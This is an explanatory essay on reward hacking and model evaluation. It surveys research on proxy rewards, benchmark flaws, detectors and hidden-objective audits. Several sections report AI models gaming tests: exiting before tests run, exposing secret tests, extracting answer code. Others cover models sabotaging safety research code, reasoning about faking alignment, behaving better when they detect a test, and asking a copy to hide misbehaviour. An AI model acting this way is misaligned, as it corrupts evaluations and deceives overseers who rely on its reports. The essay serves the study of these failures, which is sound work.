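In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too restrictive to be useful. They also want a definition of hacking that excludes rewards with no connection to the goal. Training a model on the exact opposite of the goal gives terrible results, but nobody would call that hacking a proxy.

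They start from how people choose rewards. A designer usually pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with good results when agents behave that way. In one of their traffic simulations, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the reward is average speed. When cars drive as people usually do, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes.

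Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy and the goal to be positively correlated across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as a model of ordinary driving. They count training as reward hacking if the new policy then does worse on the goal than the base policy did. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

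The correlation resembles Baker's measure of how well a bonus matches an employer's goal, but it covers only behaviour that the base policy already produces. The correlation can be high even when the proxy is badly wrong about a blocked slip road, because people rarely stop on one for long.

This definition compares a policy with a base policy rather than measuring its regret relative to the best possible policy. A policy can therefore pass while achieving very little, and a designer can make the test easy by choosing a bad base policy. The definition is still more useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy, because the base policy is often what people would use otherwise.

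### Missing attributes and rare mistakes

Designers often know what they care about but reward only the parts they can measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined what happens when a reward leaves out some attributes that people value.

Suppose a city divides 100 units of money between roads and parks, and its welfare is ln(roads) + ln(parks), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit spent on either adds less welfare than the one before. A program that adjusts the budget is rewarded only for spending on roads.

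| Roads | Parks | Reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 4.61 | −2.30 |

At first the program improves the city, because roads had too little money. After the halfway point it makes the city worse, and most of the damage comes at the end. In the last row the reward has risen by only 0.01, but welfare has fallen by 6.9. Welfare would keep falling without limit as spending on parks approached zero.

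Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind. It assumes that each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last and requires giving up more of the other attributes. The cleaning robot could safely ignore the kitchen because cleaning the attic didn't make the kitchen dirtier. The safety of leaving something out of the reward therefore depends on whether the optimiser can gain reward by using it up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the unmentioned attributes at their current levels, or having people revise the reward as the optimisation proceeds.

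Other rewards are learned from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the designers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. A natural check is to measure the reward model's average error on fresh examples.

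*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, shows why a small average error isn't enough. Suppose every answer has a true value between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 answers in the data correctly. The other answer, flattering nonsense with a true value of 0, gets a score of 1. The average error is only 0.001. But a language model trained hard on this reward will produce only flattering nonsense, because it has the highest score. Since it also has the lowest value, the regret is as large as it can be.

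For the nonsense to outscore every honest answer, the reward model must overrate it by at least 0.9, which adds at least 0.0009 to the average error. An average error below 0.0009 would therefore have ruled this out. But if the nonsense made up only one in a million answers, the average error would have to be below 0.0000009. Fluri and colleagues prove in general that a low enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, some plausible collections of data allow high regret. They find that penalising the trained policy for departing from its starting point, as RLHF usually does, doesn't remove the problem in general.

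### How hard can one push?

In the city example, the program did good before it did harm. To know when to stop, designers need a measure of how far optimisation has gone.

The simplest way to optimise a language model's answers is best-of-n sampling. The model produces n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Larger n means more optimisation pressure. Researchers measure how far this moves the answers from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new answers, of

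ln (probability under the new policy ÷ probability under the original model)

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling we can work it out exactly, if no two answers tie. Give each answer a rank u, the fraction of the original model's answers that score below it. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. Picking by score doesn't change anything else about the answers, so

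divergence = average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

When u is the rank of the best of n answers, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.4 for 10 answers and about 5.9 for 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling of n adds only about 0.7. If answers can tie, the formula gives an upper limit.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

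The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The positive numbers α and β depended on the proxy. Larger proxy models and those trained on more comparisons generally reached a higher gold score before it fell. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve based on data with n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

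The values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are chosen here for easy arithmetic, show how the best-of-n curve behaves:

| Answers (n) | Divergence | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4 | 0 |

The curve d(1 − 0.25d) peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4. The first 10 answers bring 83% of the possible improvement, so stopping there gives up little. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking begins only beyond d = 4, when the result is worse than the original model's. Optimising from d = 2 to d = 4 would therefore lose the whole improvement without counting as reward hacking.

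The best stopping point depends heavily on β. If β were 0.5, the peak would be at d = 1, or only about 6 answers, and the best of 150 would be no better than the original model. Designers can't detect this from the proxy score, which rises either way. To find the peak, they need to check a separate measure of the goal, one they don't train on, as the optimisation proceeds.

Reinforcement learning usually moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. Its gold-score curve peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it falls back to zero, d = e^(α/β), while the best-of-n curve peaks at 50% of its own zero point. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty on divergence didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty worked much like stopping early, although they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

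These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the fitted values of α and β are a poor guide to today's systems. The finding that a proxy's score can keep rising long after performance on the goal has started to fall is more likely to hold for them.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In their paper on variants of Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that can cause a proxy to diverge from a goal. A reward for good answers could fail through each of them.

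In regressional failure, the score is the answer's quality plus random error, so choosing the highest score selects partly for error. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points above average in quality. Stronger selection still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score.

Extremal failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy was reliable. Among answers of up to a page, longer ones may tend to be better, but a 50-page answer to a simple question is useless. Causal failure happens when the proxy correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Well-researched answers tend to have many references, but adding references to a careless answer doesn't improve it. Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims, such as a company that learns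 what a search engine rewards and fills its pages with it.

A designer can correct for regressional error by expecting less from high scores, and can guard against extremal failure by staying within the familiar range. Causal failure requires an experiment that changes the proxy and measures whether the goal changes too. Keeping the measure secret or changing it often may help against adversarial failure. A training run can have several of these failures at once, so the classification is more useful for suggesting checks than for diagnosing a single cause.

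### When rare errors are enormous

Regressional failure can be much worse than the example suggests if some errors are enormous. Whether this happens depends on the errors' tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL divergence penalty of any weight.

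Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The original model then produces an answer with an error above 1 million only once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new policy produces such answers once in every 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average reward rises by about 1,000, entirely from errors. But the change is so rare that the divergence is only

(1/1,000) × ln(10¹⁸ ÷ 10³) ≈ 0.035

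By comparison, choosing the better of two answers has a divergence of 0.19. By the penalty's measure, a policy with a hugely inflated reward is therefore almost identical to the original, and 999 in every 1,000 of its answers are no better than before. Larger and rarer errors would give an even higher reward for even less divergence, so no weight on the penalty prevents this.

If the errors have light tails, with the chance of an error above x falling as e^(−x), the same false gain of 1,000 requires a divergence of nearly 1,000, which an ordinary penalty would prevent. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, so heavy tails probably don't explain what Gao and colleagues saw. Heavy tails are more of a risk for other rewards. A reward based on money, clicks or the score in a buggy program could easily have a few enormous errors.

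### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a stricter penalty, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. To calculate it, one divides how often the new policy does something by how often the base policy does it, averages this ratio over the new policy's behaviour and subtracts 1. If a policy always does something that the base policy does once in a million times, the KL divergence is about 14, but the χ² divergence is about 1 million. In the heavy-tailed example, the square root of the χ² divergence is also about 1 million, far larger than the false gain of 1,000.

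Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. RLHF penalises a model for choosing differently from the base model in each situation. In a simulation of a patient with diabetes, giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step seemed harmless, but over many steps the patient's blood sugar left the healthy range. Their penalty therefore compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the two comparisons are equivalent.

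Their penalty comes with a guarantee. If the proxy and goal have correlation r under the base policy, and the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does, then

goal gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) ÷ r

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Suppose r = 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by 1.4. If χ² is 2.25, performance on the goal has improved by at least 0.6. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.5, so performance on the goal may have fallen.

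They tested the method in five settings. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The gridworld is a simple game in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the language-model setting, a large reward model represents the goal and a small one is the proxy. Higher scores are better, and the traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands:

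| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while training with the penalty did better. For traffic and diabetes, the penalty gave about 85% of the improvement that training on the goal itself would have given, but for the pandemic it gave only 11%. A penalty can stop a policy from exploiting what the reward leaves out, but it can't make the policy account for the political harm of lockdowns.

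These are also best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best result on the goal. A designer who could measure the goal well enough to choose that strength might train on it directly. Their formula suggests a strength, but it requires the correlation r, which the designer would have to estimate. The large reward model that represented the goal wasn't safe to train on either, because a policy could hack it with enough optimisation.

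### Repairing the reward

If a proxy is wrong about only a few kinds of behaviour, it may be easier to correct those errors than to restrain the policy everywhere. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automate the correction in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

Their method trains a policy on the proxy reward and records its behaviour. People then compare these recordings with ones from a reference policy, such as existing practice. The method learns a correction from their answers, adds it to the original reward and repeats the process. If a policy exploits a flaw in the reward, its recordings therefore provide examples of that flaw.

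A comparison alone doesn't show which part of the reward to change. If people prefer recording A but the proxy gives B a higher score, one could raise A's reward or lower B's. The method is biased towards lowering B's, because most known cases of hacking involve a reward that is too high for bad behaviour. It is also biased against changing the reward where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Both biases weaken as comparisons accumulate, so that the method can still correct the proxy if its errors are of another kind.

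Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method in the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and gridworld simulations. After two corrections, it did much better than every rival method in three of the four and matched the best rival in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every rival in all four, including methods that learn a reward from scratch, and it beat the reference policy. It still matched or beat its rivals when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so the reference policy doesn't have to come from an expert.

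The main limitation is that no people took part. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. Real people might find the task very hard, since a single recording in the diabetes simulation lasts 5,760 steps. Each result is also an average of only three training runs. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on the repaired reward for longer in the diabetes simulation, performance eventually got worse.

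They also prove that once the corrections stop changing the policy, it does at least as well as the reference policy. But they assume that people compare every relevant pair of recordings without error and judge each recording by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, which is hard to do when watching a simulated patient.

### Training for the worst goal that fits

Another approach is to train for the range of goals that an imperfect reward might stand for. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every goal that has a given correlation r with the proxy reward under a reference policy. They then train the policy to maximise its worst-case performance across these goals.

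This sounds impossible to compute, but the worst goal has an exact formula, which leads to the guarantee

goal gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example above, with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.4 and χ² of 2.25, the goal must have improved by at least 0.8, whereas the earlier formula guaranteed only 0.6. If χ² is 9 instead, the two formulas give almost the same lower bound, about −0.5. The new guarantee helps most when nearly all of the policy's unfamiliar behaviour goes into raising the proxy, and makes little difference when the policy has moved far from the reference for a modest proxy gain.

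Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five settings as Laidlaw and colleagues, with five training runs each. They report better worst-case results than the χ² penalty and competitive results on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic settings, they also drew 1,000 possible goals at each of several correlations, and their policies had higher and steadier average scores over a wide range.

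Unsurprisingly, a method trained for the worst case does well in the worst case. A more serious problem is that some policies did things the reference policy never does. The correlation gives no information about such behaviour, and reward hacking often consists of it. Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case score and reported separately how often the behaviour occurred. Longer training of the network that detects unfamiliar behaviour made it much rarer in some settings.

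The designers also have to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. Designers can do this without knowing the true goal, but it doesn't show that the chosen value is correct, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the real correlation is lower than r. A second version of the method assumes that the true goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time, and shows which weights would hurt the policy most. That can help designers find a flaw in the reward, but this version lost some of its advantage when the true goal depended on features it hadn't included.

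In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains several networks to estimate how good each action is and compares ratings from several annotators. Where the networks or the annotators disagree among themselves, the method treats the reward as less trustworthy and reduces it. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in gridworlds, and almost no safety violations with up to 30% noise in the ratings.

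This evidence is weaker than the other studies' because the annotators were simulated and a reduction of "up to" 93.6% is the best result, not a typical one. The method also assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. If every annotator prefers answers that sound confident, their ratings will agree, the networks trained on those ratings will probably agree too, and the model will receive the full reward for sounding confident when it is wrong.

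## Do good test scores show that a trained model does what was wanted?

Designers who have trained a model on an imperfect reward usually test it on tasks they kept out of training. A high score suggests that the model does what they wanted, but it can mislead for three reasons. Passing the test may not require the skill it is meant to measure. The model may have passed by breaking the test's rules. Or it may have learned an unintended behaviour that happens to earn the same score in the conditions tested.

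### Wrong questions and remembered answers

Programming looks unusually easy to test, because a computer can run the code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems, is drawn from real repairs to open-source software. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a human programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Automatic tests, which the model can't see, check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

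OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and thrown out the bad ones. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviews found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

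In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that the description left open. One problem is to make a diagram-drawing program use a kind of label in the code that it had been ignoring. The tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name that the original programmer chose and the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

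The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Selecting problems this way also made the audit less likely to find tests that accept wrong answers than tests that reject correct ones, because models tend to pass tests that are too lenient.

If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But models can pass an unfair test if they have memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns to test what they had memorised. Given a snippet of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix. Claude Opus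 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Given only a problem's reference number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the problem's description and fix.

Memorisation and unfair tests can together rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose a model that has memorised none of the answers solves none of the 82 faulty problems and 400 of the other 418, for a score of 80%. A weaker model solves only 380 of the 418, but passes 30 of the faulty ones by recalling names such as get_annotation, and scores 82%.

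### The replacement was no better

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic problems. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this set too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as possibly broken, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents that could run the code and the tests investigated each problem several times, and a researcher then judged 200 problems to be broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged problem and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

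This audit found faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of problems, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The two kinds of fault don't simply cancel out. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 problems. If 200 of the 731 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Nobody can correct the score without knowing which broken problems the model passed. With 200 broken problems, its pass rate on the sound ones could be anywhere from 73% to 100%.

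### Testing what a machine can mark

Even a set of sound problems may cover only part of what people want to know. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can check. Most jobs aren't like that. Performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge a model's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

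*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest results. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

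We would expect this pattern from multitask theory. Reinforcement learning and tests both work best where a program can check the answer. The part of a job that designers can most easily reward is therefore also the part they can most easily measure, so a model's scores may rise much faster than its usefulness.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam says he thinks this has already happened. He compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts imply, and that between June and October OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than forecast. Such data is biased by which tasks staff choose to hand over, but those tasks are at least closer to ordinary use than a test with an answer key.

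### One model, three results

METR's measure works as follows. METR knows roughly how long skilled people take over each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It gives a model six attempts at each one and fits a curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time that people need for the task, and k describes how sharply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the value of t at which it has a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work on its own.

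METR (2026) attempted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

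METR then calculated the horizon under three rules:

| How METR treats a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As if it had never happened | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how a few disputed attempts can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 12 attempts at tasks that take people 24 hours. It solves 4 honestly, fails 4 and cheats on 4. Its success rate is a third if the cheats count as failures, a half if METR discards them and two thirds if they count as successes. With k = 1, the formula gives horizons of 12, 24 and 48 hours. With k = ½, where success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, the horizons are 6, 24 and 96 hours.

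Counting cheats as failures shows what the model achieved without cheating, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that found a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for solving a task when it may only have found the answer.

Discarding the attempts in which a model cheats can bias the horizon in either direction. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding the cheats removes attempts that would otherwise have failed and makes the horizon too long, whereas if it cheats whenever cheating is quicker, the rule removes likely successes and makes the horizon too short. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two days of work to more than five years.

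METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which rules out two of the estimates and much of the interval around the other. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any cheat it missed would count as a success. METR adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the wording of the instructions, so different prompts might have changed the figures.

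The choice of rule changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier rival, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. But it based this on long-term trends and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures.

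### How much cheating can testers catch?

Other models have behaved similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that, before OpenAI's audit, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied the answers from the projects' records of past changes.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a test called CheatBench to measure how often models take such shortcuts. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek and 78% for Grok. These rates are for the benchmark's tasks and may differ from how often the models cheat in ordinary work. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says an instruction such as "Do your own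 work" can sometimes control the behaviour.

Any such figure is only as accurate as the method used to detect cheating. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, studied records of AI agents doing computer tasks, some of which the agents had completed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They compared a large language model that reads and judges the whole record with a detector network of about 14 million parameters. The network is small enough to train on a laptop and costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per record.

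With each detector set so that it wrongly accused 5% of honest runs, these were the shares of hacks they caught:

| Detector | Agent's written reasoning visible | Only its actions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judges (full data set) | 62% | 44% |
| Small network (held-out runs) | 83% | 23% |

The network's 23% comes from a version that Belenky and colleagues trained on actions alone. The two rows use different sets of runs, but the network still did better when both were tested on the same held-out runs with reasoning visible, with 83% against the judge's 71%.

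The drop in the last column is the more important result. Without the agent's reasoning, many hacks look like ordinary work, because honest and dishonest agents both list and read files. A detector that depends on the reasoning fails if the agent stops writing down what it is doing.

The 83% may also be too high. The agents hacked because a prompt had told them to, and agents that hack unprompted may leave different traces. A language model then rewrote the hacking agents' reasoning to remove references to that prompt, but the honest runs were apparently left unedited. A detector could therefore be partly recognising the rewriting.

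Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve a hack, a detector with these error rates catches about 17 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, so only about a quarter of its alarms are real. This is manageable if someone checks each alarm, and METR has several people review the runs that its automatic searches flag. Checking every alarm is much harder for millions of training runs.

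*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports better-looking results for agents that play simple games or control simulated robots. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacks, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. However, some of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which the researchers could measure because they had built or chosen the simulations. Designers who can't measure the true objective have the most need for a detector, but they couldn't use the full set.

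Training a model to avoid whatever a detector flags turns the detector into a proxy, and training then favours any hack that the detector misses. METR commends OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because doing so could teach a model to hide its intentions there, where detectors work best.

### Running past the coin

A model can also pass a sound test without gaming it and still have learned the wrong thing, as in the maze where every door was red. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this kind of goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

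The trained agent reached the coin reliably, even in new levels generated in the same way. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies and jumped the gaps, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned how to get through the levels without learning the goal its designers had in mind.

Testing the agent on another million levels of the original kind would not have revealed this fault. It would have lowered the 3/n bound on the failure rate only for levels with the coin at the end. One level with the coin in the middle gives better evidence, because there an agent that runs to the right behaves differently from one that seeks the coin. Once the researchers knew about the fault, it was fairly easy to reduce. When they moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often.

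For a game agent, one can list a few plausible objectives and build a level that shows which one it learned. A language model deals with so many situations that nobody can list all the objectives that would fit its training. The model may also learn a wrong objective much broader than a preference for the right-hand side.

### From cheating at code to sabotage

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. They taught a language model about several ways to cheat at programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. One was to make the program quit before any test has run, with a signal that means success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's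 own training that they knew to be vulnerable to these tricks.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of quite different misbehaviour, which nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried in 12% of cases to sabotage the work in ways that would make cheating harder to detect. It also sometimes reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims.

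The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent, such as the work on the safety project. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have seen good scores and missed the problem.

One simple remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated at the programming tasks, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This suggests that the harm comes less from the tricks themselves than from what the model learns when it gets a reward for something it treats as forbidden.

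The experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and selected tasks where the tricks would work. But the tasks came from real training, and the CheatBench results suggest that models need little help to find tricks.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Like Volkswagen's software, language models can often detect when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models records from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

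This matters most for tests of whether a model behaves well. In the same year, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to train two models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about what they had done. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

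But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if it treated the situation as a test and more if it didn't. Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Suppose a model takes covert actions 10% of the time when it believes the situation is real, and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 96% of tests, it will take covert actions in only 0.4% of them. If it mistakes one real situation in ten for a test, it will take covert actions in 9% of real situations. These numbers are invented, but testers who measure a rate of 0.4% cannot rule them out unless they also know how often the model recognised the tests.

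A model that recognises it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. In a February progress report, METR (2026) warned that capable models may hold back on such tests. A low score on a dangerous skill may therefore not mean that the model lacks the skill. METR has improved its automatic monitors to look for deliberate underperformance as well as cheating.

METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol reports that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices crude misbehaviour would probably notice worse. It said a future model that misbehaved much less might worry it more, because that model could have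 learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release can't show whether such a model behaves better or has only learned to avoid detection, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's systems.

### Searching for an objective that somebody planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried to measure how much such access helps. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

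The model's aim was to please reward models by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just the specific behaviours it was trained to show. Finally, they trained it not to admit the aim when asked.

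The teams had three days and didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model. Three of them could inspect the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, as a customer would, and it didn't find the aim.

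This result fits METR's view that access matters, but four teams are a very small sample, and the fourth may have differed from the others in skill or luck. The result is stronger evidence that a hidden aim can be found at all, because the model's training included practice at concealing it.

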